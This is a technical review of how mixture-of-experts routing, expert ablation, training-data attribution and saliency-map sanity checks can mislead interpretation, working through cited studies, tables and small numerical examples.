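Many mixtures of experts have spread because their designers trained them to have it. Ismail, Arik and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Mixture of Experts*, built models that send each input to a single expert, such as a linear formula or a small decision tree that a person can read. During training, they add a penalty for neglecting experts. If U is an expert's mean selection weight and k is a constant, the formula is:

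penalty = average over experts of exp(−k × U) − exp(−k)

With four experts and k set to 10, the penalty is 0.75 if one expert gets everything, 0.22 for the invented film shares and 0.08 for equal shares. Ismail and colleagues want every expert to be useful without forcing equal use, but equal use still gives the lowest penalty. Another penalty is lower when the experts make different predictions. Spread across experts in the finished model is weak evidence about the data, because training encourages it whatever the data.

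The penalty may still be worth having. On a store-sales prediction task, removing it raised the typical error from 1,299 to 1,370 with a simple router and from 671 to 711 with a neural network router. These increases are smaller than the standard deviations reported for the full models, about 97 and 94, so they may be due to chance.

The link is even closer for the balancing penalty of the Switch Transformer, a language model with many experts. Candocia and colleagues show that, in an idealised case, this penalty equals the number of experts divided by their squared version of the effective number. Training in that case directly increases the effective number, which is what the check measures, so a high value mainly shows that the penalty worked.

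The type of penalty can matter as much as its presence. *Design and Behavior of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Layers in CNN-based Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compared three penalties on street scenes, using models with eight experts. The Switch penalty led to varied use of several experts, another left about three dominant, and a third left only a few active for most kinds of object. Because the trained models differ, their correct attributions may differ too. But a prediction based only on the street scenes would have been the same for all three models, so it would have been wrong for at least one.

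Candocia and colleagues generated synthetic data from a known number of clusters, each with its own linear formula, and trained models with more experts than clusters. When training could set each expert's overall share freely, the models concentrated the inputs on about as many experts as there were clusters, while balancing penalties spread them over more experts. The clusters in this kind of data are cleaner than any in film ratings, but the result suggests leaving out the penalty when the model is meant to show how many experts are needed. The film and music models had no balancing penalty, which makes their distributions easier to interpret, although their selection formula favours small subsets of features.

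Even when inputs go to the right experts, the attributions to features may be wrong. Ismail and colleagues created data with three features, in which the label equals x1 for one group of inputs, x2 for another and x3 for the rest. Both routers sent most of each group to its own expert. With the simple router, each expert gave the most weight to the correct feature. With the neural network router, the expert for the x1 group gave the most weight to x2. A table of expert use would have looked right in both cases. That expert is linear, so its weights correctly describe what the model does, but the largest weight is not on the feature that determines the label.

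### Experts that learn the same thing

Spread also means little if the experts are interchangeable. Suppose experts 2 and 3 in the film example make almost the same prediction for every item. The split between their shares of 0.30 and 0.33 is then arbitrary, and we should count them as one expert with a share of 0.63. The effective number of experts falls from 3.3 to 2.1.

A random router makes such duplicates more likely, because every expert trains on the same mixture of inputs. Balancing penalties can have a similar effect. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) attributes redundancy mainly to experts receiving similar sets of tokens. When the weights are nearly equal, a slight change to an input can send it to another expert, so the same kinds of token end up spread across all the experts.

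In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found duplicate features in a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a small number of active features. Some designers divide these features among experts to save computation. In one earlier design with 32 experts, a balancing penalty was not enough to make the experts specialise, and several learned overlapping or identical features. The design had 32 times as many features as an ordinary sparse autoencoder that needed the same computation, but it was no better at reconstructing the language model's state. Activating several experts at a time and amplifying the differences between features within each expert removed 99% of the redundancy.

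Equal workloads can't reveal this problem, because two experts that each process half of the tokens may process the same half or opposite halves. In *Function Over Form*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore record which tokens each expert receives and penalise overlap between these records. They argue that penalties for uneven workloads suppress specialisation by pushing experts to process tokens whether or not the tokens suit them.

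Anyone reporting an effective number should therefore also compare the experts in pairs, ideally by running them on the same inputs and measuring how often their predictions agree. The film experts can be duplicates even though they receive different features, because a film's learned vector may contain much of the information in its genre and year. Measuring how much the model depends on either expert in a pair requires removing experts and observing the output, since agreement between them does not show this.

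### Expert use follows the variety of the inputs

The spread of a model's attributions depends on the test data as well as on the model. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied language models with many experts and counted how many experts and neurons contributed heavily to the answers. Both counts rose when the questions came from more subject areas. The neuron count was about the same for 600 questions from three areas as for 900 from one. The expert count was less useful because usually more than 90% of the experts contributed to at least one answer, which left little room for an increase.

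An effective number of 3 on one dataset and 2 on another may therefore reflect more varied inputs in the first. Comparisons between models should use the same inputs, and comparisons between datasets should use samples of the same size. The architecture can also affect the result, because some language models have shared experts, which process every input regardless of the router. In the models with shared experts that Ying and colleagues examined, the ten most frequently used experts were all shared. Including shared experts makes expert use look concentrated even if the router distributes inputs widely among the rest.

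### Comparing spread with the results of retraining

The strongest test of spread measures so far comes from music. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, examined methods that attribute a generated piece of music to the training songs that influenced it, which matters for copyright and for paying artists. They tested their measures on a model for which the correct answer was known, then applied them to a larger model for which it was unknown.

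An attribution method produces a matrix of scores, with a row for each segment of training music and a column for each query, which is a piece of music to be explained. Collapse means every query gets nearly the same ranking of segments. The known answer is the linear datamodelling score, or LDS. To compute it, researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of its examples and use the total to predict how the retrained model will behave on a query. The LDS is the correlation between the predicted and actual behaviour, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

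Han and colleagues calculate four measures that need no retraining. The inter-query correlation is the average absolute correlation between the scores in each pair of columns. If three segments score 3, 1 and 2 for one query and 6, 2 and 4 for another, the correlation is 1, because the second column is twice the first. It would also be 1 if the second column were −3, −1 and −2, although the ranking would be reversed.

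The leading singular-value share is based on singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns. In each pattern, every column is a multiple of one fixed list of segment scores. If σ1 is the largest singular value, which gives the strength of the largest pattern, the formula is:

leading share = σ1² / sum of all σ²

In the example with the doubled column, a single pattern explains the whole matrix, so the share is 1. But a large constant can also raise the share. If three segments score 101, 100 and 100 for one query and 100, 101 and 100 for another, the share is above 0.9999 even though the top segment differs. The remaining measures are the combined share of the next four patterns and the offset share, which is the part of the squared scores due to each column's average. The offset share is also close to 1 in this example. Han and colleagues treat lower values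 as better for all four measures.

Their known answer came from a model trained on piano music, with 5,000 training segments and 178 queries. GradDot multiplies the gradient for a training segment by the gradient for the query. TracIn sums these products over several stages of training, GradCos ignores the gradients' lengths, and TRAK also adjusts for similarities among the training gradients. The bottom row of the table, added here, gives the values expected from independent random scores in a matrix of this size.

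| Method | LDS | Inter-query correlation | Leading share | Next four | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.318 | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.067 | 0.0002 |
| TracIn | 0.149 | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.229 | 0.037 |
| GradCos | 0.112 | 0.123 | 0.137 | 0.241 | 0.038 |
| GradDot | 0.089 | 0.129 | 0.147 | 0.238 | 0.035 |
| Random scores | 0 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.0002 |

Han and colleagues write that all four measures rank the methods in the same order as the LDS, but according to their figures, only the inter-query correlation and the leading share do. The share of the next four patterns ranks GradDot ahead of GradCos, and the offset share ranks GradDot second.

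A random order of four methods would match the LDS ranking one time in 24, and trying several measures makes a chance match more likely. The methods are also closely related. Three of them have similar inter-query correlations, between 0.106 and 0.129, so the clearest result is that TRAK differs from the others and is better. This evidence is useful, but it comes from one model and one collection of piano music.

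The random row shows a more basic limit of the measures, since random scores would beat TRAK on three of them and tie with it on the fourth despite having no relation to the training data's influence. The measures could separate these four methods because all four have some connection with the model, but they could not have identified a method with none.

### Applying the measures where retraining is too expensive

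The larger model generates audio in three stages, called semantic, coarse and fine. Han and colleagues trained it on 67,219 tracks and used 7,148 queries per stage. They could not feasibly retrain it often enough to compute the LDS. They tested four attribution methods at each stage, along with three audio encoders that only measure how much each training track sounds like the query.

For each query, they took the 300 tracks with the highest attribution scores and measured how similar these were in rhythm, harmony and timbre. They expressed each similarity in standard deviations above or below the average for random groups of 300. High timbre similarity might suggest that a method finds tracks that influenced the output's timbre, but it could also mean that the method returns the same similar-sounding tracks for every query.

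To tell these explanations apart, Han and colleagues subtracted the leading pattern from the matrix and repeated the analysis. The table shows some of their results and whether they judged each case to have collapsed.

| Method and stage | Leading share | Inter-query correlation | Timbre score | Timbre score after subtraction | Judged collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCos, coarse | 1.000 | 0.997 | +29.56 | −7.57 | Yes |
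| TRAK, coarse | 0.993 | 0.991 | −7.58 | −1.93 | Yes |
| FactGraSS, fine | 0.866 | 0.663 | −4.81 | −4.80 | Yes |
| TRAK, fine | 0.772 | 0.641 | +0.73 | +0.55 | No |
| FactGraSS, semantic | 0.006 | 0.012 | +2.47 | +2.68 | No |
| MERT (audio encoder) | 0.437 | 0.358 | +4.84 | +2.78 | No |

GradCos at the coarse stage had by far the highest timbre score. Removing the shared pattern lowered the score from +29.56 to −7.57 and the proportion of queries with a positive score from 99.8% to 1.1%. The original score reflected one fixed group of similar tracks that came up for almost every query. Without the spread measures, a researcher might have chosen this method as the best for tracing timbre.

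Less extreme cases are harder to judge because there is no fixed threshold for collapse. FactGraSS and TRAK have similar inter-query correlations at the fine stage, 0.663 and 0.641, but Han and colleagues count only FactGraSS as collapsed. Removing the shared pattern barely changed FactGraSS's timbre score. On the piano model, they described the rankings of TracIn and GradDot as largely independent of the query, although the correlations were only 0.106 and 0.129, which means that two queries share less than 2% of the variation in their scores.

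A universal threshold would be hard to set because the expected inter-query correlation of random scores depends on the number of segments. It is about 0.011 with 5,000 segments, but less than 0.001 with the million segments of the fine stage. Correct attributions may also overlap, because similar queries can have the same influences. If every query were a slow piano piece, we would expect many of the same training songs to rank highly, and only retraining could show how many.

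A method can pass these checks without measuring influence, as MERT did. MERT compares recordings by their sound and never uses the music generator, so it can't measure which songs influenced the generator. It was still judged query-dependent, and its timbre and harmony scores were the highest of any case not judged collapsed. Han and colleagues therefore treat its results as information about the encoder.

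Subtracting the shared pattern is more informative than comparing a correlation with an arbitrary threshold, because it shows whether a conclusion depends on that pattern. The positive timbre result for GradCos depended on it, but the small positive result for TRAK at the fine stage did not. The TRAK result still has a weakness, because its harmony score at that stage changed from −5.70 to +1.25 when Han and colleagues raised a regularisation constant from 0 to 0.01, and only retraining could show which setting gives the more accurate attributions.

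## Whether the selected expert is the one that mattered

Measures of spread show how a model distributes inputs among its experts, but not whether the selected expert was responsible for the output or whether its inputs explain that output. In Afchar and Hennequin's model, an expert's prediction depends only on its own subset of the features. In a language model, however, every expert in a layer receives the whole hidden state, a list of numbers for each token that already includes information from earlier words. We therefore can't tell from the selection which inputs mattered, and can only ask whether the expert, as a component, contributed to the output.

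### Selection weights depend on every feature

Even with restricted inputs, the guarantee covers the experts' predictions but not their shares of the weight. An expert's raw weight depends only on its own features, but the model divides it by the sum of all the weights, which depends on every feature. In the earlier example, the experts on X1, on X2 and on both had confidences of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.95, and the expert on X1 had 77% of the weight. If only X2 changes, and the second confidence rises to 0.95 while the others stay the same, the share of the expert on X1 falls to 49% and the model selects the expert on X2. Whether the model attributes its prediction to X1 alone therefore also depends on X2.

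In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) prove that a selection reveals nothing beyond the selected values if and only if its probability depends on those values alone. They note that ordinary normalisation breaks this condition, because the denominator depends on all the features.

This does no harm in the eight-cluster toy task because, with ideal experts, no cluster makes both single-feature experts confident, so they never compete for weight. The same isn't guaranteed for film ratings.

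The way the experts are trained limits the damage. Afchar and Hennequin's training formula weights each example by the expert's raw weight, before the division. That weight depends only on the expert's own features, so it changes how much each combination of feature values counts, but not how often each label occurs with that combination. An ideal expert therefore still learns the true frequency of the label given its features. If training used the divided weights, the expert on X1 would learn mainly from examples where X2 was uninformative, and its predictions would be right only for inputs that the model sends to it.

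### When the choice of expert carries the answer

Suppose a model has two experts, A, which always outputs yes, and B, which always outputs no. If the router sees the whole input, it can make the model perfectly accurate by sending each input to the expert with the right answer. The router then does all the predicting, so the features that A and B receive don't explain the model's predictions.

Joint training can produce this behaviour. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined L2X, which trains a feature selector together with a predictor that receives only the selected features. On images of handwritten digits, L2X reached an accuracy of 96.0% with a single pixel per image. One pixel's brightness cannot distinguish ten digits. The selector, which receives the whole image, had learned to recognise the digit and pick a pixel whose position encoded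 it for the predictor. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the features determine the label and there are at least as many features as classes, then under a penalty on the number of features, the best solution selects at most one feature per input.

A selector's choice can also convey only part of the information needed to predict the label. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) uses an example with three fair coin flips, *a*, *b* and *c*, each 0 or 1. If *c* is 1, the label equals *a* 90% of the time. If *c* is 0, it equals *b* 90% of the time. A router could read *c* and send each input to an expert on *a* or an expert on *b*. The model would be as accurate as possible, but its attributions would never include *c*.

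If a is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. If we also learn that the model selected the expert on a, the probability rises to 0.9, because the selection reveals that c is 1. Puli and colleagues define encoding by this difference. An explanation encodes if, with non-zero probability, it selects values for which

P(label | selected values, and that they were selected) ≠ P(label | selected values)

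Their definition suggests a test for a mixture of experts with restricted inputs. For each expert, we train one simple model to predict the label from the expert's features, and another that also receives whether the mixture selected that expert. If the second model predicts better on held-out data, the selection carries information about the label beyond what the expert's features provide.

### Detecting and preventing encoding

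Jethani and colleagues' own test, EVAL-X, trains a separate model to predict the label from random subsets of the features. The model never sees the selector's choices during training, so it cannot learn the code. Given L2X's single pixels, it was right 11.4% of the time, barely better than guessing among ten digits. It was right 86.7% of the time on selections from REAL-X, a method they also propose, whose predictor is trained on random subsets too. That shared training may favour REAL-X in this comparison. However, two radiologists who compared four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays also ranked REAL-X first, with an average rank of 1.08.

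Puli and colleagues show that EVAL-X, the average log-probability of the label given only the selected values, can still score an encoding explanation higher than a non-encoding one. They propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a constant, which they set to 20, times the information the selection gives about the label beyond what the values give. The table gives both scores for the coin-flip example, calculated from the exact probabilities.

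| Selected features | Information added by the selection | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | 0.10 | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| c always | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| a and c if c = 1, b and c if c = 0 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

EVAL-X ranks the encoding explanation above the one that always shows c. It gives the best score to the explanation that shows everything the choice depends on, but a method limited to one feature cannot produce that explanation. When Puli and colleagues imposed that limit on REAL-X in simulations, it produced the encoding explanation for at least 80% of the inputs. STRIPE-X ranks the encoding explanation last, but it relies on learned estimates of the added information. With such a large constant, an error in those estimates can give a poor score to an explanation that does not encode.

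A designer can also exploit EVAL-X. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film reviews made by picking words that signal the model's predicted label, using no other information from the model. These explanations passed the EVAL-X threshold meant to detect encoding.

Written explanations can leave out the deciding feature too. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge short film reviews and list every word it had relied on. Some reviews used one adjective for the film and another for the reviewer's day, then ended with an instruction to swap the two. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the right adjective but not the sentence that determined which adjective was right.

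The surest way to prevent this is to restrict the selector's inputs. Oosterhuis and colleagues' method, sequential unmasking without reversion, reveals features in rounds. Each decision to stop or reveal another feature uses only the values already revealed, and no later round can hide a feature again, so the final selection cannot depend on the value of a feature that stays hidden. A mixture of experts could work the same way by running the X1 expert first and using X2 only if that expert's confidence was low. However, X1 would then appear in every attribution, even where X2 alone would have been enough.

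Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, raise a different objection to REAL-X, that it finds the features that matter to its own predictor rather than to the model under study. They instead fill the unselected positions with values from other training examples, reconstruct a complete input and run the original classifier on it. The filling makes it harder to read a code from which positions were selected, but the result also depends on how well the reconstruction works.

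### Removing experts from language models

For a language model, the test of whether an expert mattered is to remove it and measure how the output changes. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) did this with three models in *From Observation to Intervention*.

| Model | Experts per layer | Selected per token |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 60, plus 1 shared | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64, plus 2 shared | 6 |

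The tests covered four statistics that engineers use to choose which experts to delete when shrinking a model: how often the router selects an expert, the expert's mean weight when selected, the average size of its activations, and how much those activations vary. Each statistic is computed over a large body of text, not for the token in question.

Engmann and colleagues tested each combination of model, statistic and layer at 200 positions in Wikipedia text. At each position they ranked the selected experts by the statistic, set the top expert's output to zero and recorded the increase in loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token). They then did the same for the bottom expert. If the statistic identifies important experts, removing the top one should usually increase the loss more. They measured the difference between the two increases with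 Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

With five layers per model, there were 60 combinations. Every effect was below 0.23. Only one result, 0.222 for the variation in activations at Qwen's last layer, passed a t-test at the threshold corrected for the number of tests (p < 0.0025). Engmann and colleagues dismissed it as noise because a second test, which does not assume normally distributed data, gave p = 0.036.

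As a control, they ranked the experts by their selection weights on the token itself. These weights predicted importance at OLMoE's last layer (d = 0.231, p = 0.0013), but none of the other 14 combinations of model and layer passed the corrected threshold. This control matters most here because an attribution uses the weight on the particular input. By this measure, the selected expert with the largest weight was hardly more likely to matter than the one with the smallest.

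Engmann and colleagues use the control to argue that their experiment could detect a real effect, but the control's effect is only slightly larger than the dismissed one. Its p-value on the second test was 0.019, which also misses the control's corrected threshold of 0.01. With 200 positions, an observed effect had to reach about 0.22 to pass the t-test in the main experiment, so a true effect of 0.15 would have passed less than one time in five.

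The paper also describes the signs of the effects as inconsistent, as they would be by chance. Yet 44 of the 60 effects are positive, including 14 of the 15 for activation size. There is probably a real effect, but it is too small to be of much use. The average effect for activation size is about 0.06. If the differences followed a bell curve, the expert with the larger activations would matter more about 53% of the time.

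### Why removing one expert often changes little

A second experiment helps to explain the weak effects. Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of the eight selected experts from one OLMoE layer at a time, starting with the one with the largest weight. The table shows the increase in loss, in nats, at 500 positions per layer.

| Layer | Mean, 1 removed | Mean, 7 removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
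| 7 | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.431 |

An increase of 0.083 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 8%. So for most tokens in the early and middle layers, no single expert was the one that mattered, because the model could do without nearly all of them. Even at layer 15, the median increase after seven removals was below 0.02 nats. But for the worst-affected 5% of tokens, the increase was at least 2.6 nats, enough to cut the probability of the correct token by 93%. A few tokens therefore depend heavily on the experts in this layer, which an average over all tokens would not show.

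These removals affected one layer at a time. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes another model, in which setting the experts' outputs to zero raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 33.9 to 494.5. A model can depend on its experts as a group even if removing any single one has little effect.

Single experts also matter more in some models. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, on a prompt about a patient with a serious diagnosis, removing the expert with the largest weight in one layer cut the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. This effect was among the largest, and the prompt suited the expert, so the result doesn't show how much a single expert typically matters.

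Engmann and colleagues limit their claims. They removed experts at single positions, whereas engineers who shrink a model delete experts everywhere and then retrain. They do not claim that the true effects are zero. All three models use only 7 to 13% of their experts per token, and the result may differ for models with fewer experts and less redundancy. They also do not explain why only OLMoE's last layer stood out.

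In *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*, Ghosh, Nath and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a system that routes questions among ten complete language models. Some frequently used models had little influence. Influence here means how sensitive the system's choice of model was to what each one had written, as measured by gradients, not how much each one affected the final answer.

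### Experts that match their descriptions

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, reach a more favourable conclusion about OLMoE. They had a language model describe each expert in a sentence, using passages on which the expert was highly active. They measured activity by multiplying the size of the expert's output by its selection weight, because a selected expert can output almost nothing.

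To test the descriptions, the researchers randomly chose 10 experts from each of three layers and generated 20 sentences per expert from its description. Each sentence had a trigger word, which should activate the expert, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They then estimated how much each expert in the layer directly added to the model's score for the target. In most cases, the tested expert was the top contributor or among the top eight. On control sentences written for other experts, the model left the tested expert unselected 80% of the time.

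Both figures need a baseline. OLMoE selects eight of its 64 experts per token, so an average expert goes unselected 87.5% of the time. The 80% on control sentences is therefore no better than chance. An unselected expert contributes nothing, so almost any selected expert will be among the top eight contributors. The test does show that the descriptions predict when the model selects an expert, and that the expert is sometimes the largest contributor in its layer.

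This is compatible with Engmann and colleagues' result, because an expert's direct contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose an expert adds 0.3 to the score for "room", and only one other word is possible. If "room" leads by 5 points, its probability is 99.3%, and removing the expert raises the loss by 0.002 nats. If the two words have equal scores, the same removal raises the loss by 0.16 nats, about 70 times as much. Later layers may also compensate for the missing contribution. The studies also used different inputs, as Herbst and colleagues wrote sentences to suit each expert while Engmann and colleagues sampled ordinary text.

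The results would conflict only if the descriptions were supposed to show which experts the output depends on. Herbst and colleagues call their test causal, but they removed no experts, even though they recommend checking descriptions by ablation (removing a component and measuring the effect). Removing their 30 experts on the sentences written for them would largely settle whether the output depends on those experts.

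An expert may also be too large a unit. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons inside the experts of six models by their weighted contribution to the output of their layer. Two text samples from the same domain, such as medicine or code, shared 58 to 74% of their top neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24%. Each domain's neurons were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also held neurons for other domains. Two inputs can therefore go to the same expert and use largely different parts of it, which fits *RouterInterp*'s finding that unrelated text features activate the same expert. In such a model, knowing that expert 12 was selected does not identify a single role for it, even if removing it changes the output.

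### Running the ablation

To check a selection, we remove the selected expert, an unselected one and a random one on the same inputs, and compare the changes in the output. We first have to decide how to weight the remaining experts. The table uses the example with confidences of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.95, where the model's output is 0.86. In the middle column, the remaining experts keep their raw weights. In the last column, the model recalculates the weights as if the removed expert had never existed. In both cases, we then divide the weights by their new sum.

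| Expert removed | Output, raw weights kept | Output, raw weights recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| X1 only (selected) | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| X2 only | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Removing the selected expert changes the output most when the raw weights are kept, but hardly at all when the weights are recalculated, because the joint expert also receives X1 and compensates for the loss. The first version measures what the expert contributed when the model ran, and the second measures whether the output depended on that expert. Neither shows whether the output depended on X1. Testing that would require removing both experts that receive X1, which leaves only the expert on X2 and an output of 0.40.

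In a language model that runs only the selected experts, removing an unselected expert at a single position should change nothing, so any change points to a programming error. Engmann and colleagues ran a similar check and confirmed that removing an expert had a larger effect where it was active than where it was not. Replacing the selected expert with an unselected one, at the same weight, is more informative. If the output stays the same, the router's choice between the two did not matter.

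The random expert should come from the other experts the router selected for the same token. If we compared the selected expert with one that never ran, any expert with a noticeable output would look important. With several random draws per token, we can also see whether the expert with the largest weight stands out from the rest or all are equally dispensable.

The inputs should include a random sample as well as any chosen to fit the expert's description, and results for the two groups should be reported separately. Detecting an effect of d = 0.1 with 80% power takes about 800 positions for a single test, and more if there are many tests. The median and the worst 5% should be reported along with the mean, because the damage can be concentrated in a few tokens.

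The output depended on the selected expert if removing that expert does clearly more damage than removing a random active one, and a substitute does not repair the damage. This does not justify an attribution to the expert's inputs. The expert that always outputs yes would pass these ablations, so a model with restricted inputs also needs the test for encoding.

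## Randomisation and removal tests on real data

Expert ablation tests attributions to parts of a model. For attributions to input features, researchers mostly rely on randomisation tests and removal tests, which are also proxy checks.

### Scrambling the weights

An edge detector uses neither a model nor training data, yet its output looks much like an attribution map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a plausible map may have little to do with the model, and they proposed two tests to check whether a map depends on the model.

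The first test checks whether an attribution changes when we replace the network's trained weights with random numbers. We randomise the output layer first, then each layer below it in turn until no trained weights are left, and compare the new attribution at each step with the trained network's attribution. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing.

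By the end of the randomisation, the network can no longer recognise anything. If the attribution is still the same, it does not depend on what the network learned, so it cannot help an engineer find the network's faults. If the attribution changes, we know only that it depends on the weights, but a wrong attribution can also depend on them.

The Gradient method passed, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map by weighting the outputs of the network's last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers were random. It computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps, also failed.

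The result was less clear for Integrated Gradients and for gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. The outline of a bird remained visible in both methods' maps after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they used absolute values, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept the signs.

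The input can explain this difference. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black, with a value of 0, and the rest are white. Two networks have unrelated random gradients, equally likely to be positive or negative. Gradient × input is 0 at every black pixel for both networks, so the rank correlation between their attributions is about 0.98 if the researcher takes absolute values and about 0 if the researcher keeps the signs. The same method therefore fails or passes depending on that choice. Sundararajan and Taly raised this objection in 2018, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*.

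### Scrambling the labels

In the second test, we shuffle the training labels and train a new network on them. The network can fit these labels only by memorising them, so its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it correctly classified more than 95% of the shuffled training data, then compared its attributions with those of a network trained on the true labels. If an attribution for a CT scan stays the same when we train the network on shuffled diagnoses, it cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

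The Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially. The Guided Backpropagation maps also changed, but they still highlighted most of the digit, so someone who saw only the map from the network trained on shuffled labels might have found it convincing.

Afchar and Hennequin did not run this test, but it would suit their film model. If we shuffled the labels that record which users rated which films, descriptions of viewers and films would no longer predict them. Expert 4, the only one with both learned vectors, is best able to memorise individual pairs, so we would expect its share to rise well above 34%. If the shares stayed about the same, they would probably reflect the selection formula more than the film ratings.

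### When the task makes the maps similar

A method can fail the weight test even though its attributions are correct. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) gives the example of a handwritten digit on an empty background. A trained network should use the digit, so a correct attribution highlights it. A network with random weights may also respond to the digit, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps are then similar, but this does not show that the method ignores the model.

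To remove this ambiguity, they designed tasks in which trained and random networks should have different attributions. For one dataset, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. For another dataset, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and took the label from the photograph that belonged to a chosen group of classes. A network trained on these pairs was about 77% accurate.

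In the examples shown, Guided Backpropagation passes the test on these tasks. Its map for the trained network highlights the espresso, while its map for a random network highlights both photographs. The plain gradient also passes. The evidence is a few pictures without similarity scores, so we can't tell how often the maps differ this clearly. But the pictures show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, which the original result had put in doubt.

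The test may also be too easy. Both methods passed it on the new tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to prefer one over the other based on this test.

### When part of the model survives

The order of randomisation also affects the result. Adebayo and colleagues started at the output, which leaves the lower layers trained until near the end. Binder and colleagues point out that if the lower layers do not respond to a feature, such as the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either. A correct attribution therefore gives the lake almost no credit whether the upper layers are trained or random, so the maps for the two cases should be partly alike.

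Strong signals from the trained layers also tend to stay strong. Suppose two equally large groups of channels feed into a neuron, and every activation in one group is ten times as large as those in the other. The neuron's weights are drawn at random from a bell curve around zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time, by a formula from Binder and colleagues. The image regions that produce the strong signals will therefore often dominate the attribution under both the trained and the random weights.

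Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 image classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores. Because the model had changed little, a correct attribution should also have changed little, and the weight test would have penalised it for that.

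Starting at the input avoids much of this, because later layers receive scrambled signals. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) introduced a method that explains how close two inputs are in a model's internal representation, and ran the test on it in both directions and one layer at a time. The maps lost their structure as soon as the first layer was randomised, whichever end the test started from. The order evidently matters less for some methods than for others, although the paper's evidence comes from its own method.

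### When noise gets the best score

The weight test gives better scores to attributions that change more, so noise scores well. A method that generated new random numbers for every attribution would have a correlation of about zero with its own earlier map, which is close to a perfect score. Binder and colleagues prove a similar result for the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images and was one of the measures in the original tests. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, so the Gradient method's good result may be partly due to noise rather than sensitivity to the model.

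*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM for a different reason. Some structure from the input survives randomisation, which can keep similarity deceptively high. The paper instead uses the rank correlation of absolute values and a comparison of local edge directions. Noise would still do well on the rank correlation.

The same paper uses a special rule to score LIME and KernelSHAP. When all of a ResNet-50's layers are random, its output no longer depends on the image segments that these two methods use as features, so both methods give every segment the same value. A correlation with a constant map is undefined, so the paper sets it to 0, the score for complete change. The constant map is reasonable because no segment affects the output, but the score is set by convention rather than measured.

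*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revised weight randomisation tests. The smooth version averages the attributions over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which cancels much of the noise in the attributions. With this test, the attributions from gradient-based methods looked much more similar before and after randomisation, so part of these methods' earlier advantage probably came from noise.

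The efficient version compares only the original network with a fully random one. It sorts the attribution values into bins and calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is higher when the values are spread over more bins. The score is:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

An increase from 2.0 to 2.5 gives a score of 0.25. The idea is that an attribution for a random network should look more disordered. But the histogram doesn't record where the values are. If an attribution moved from a bird to the sky and kept the same set of values, the score would be 0 even though the map had changed.

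The efficient version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient-based methods, reversing one of the best-known results of the original test. It also gave random attributions lower scores than the original test did, but in some settings they still ranked slightly above GradCAM or SmoothGrad (Gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input).

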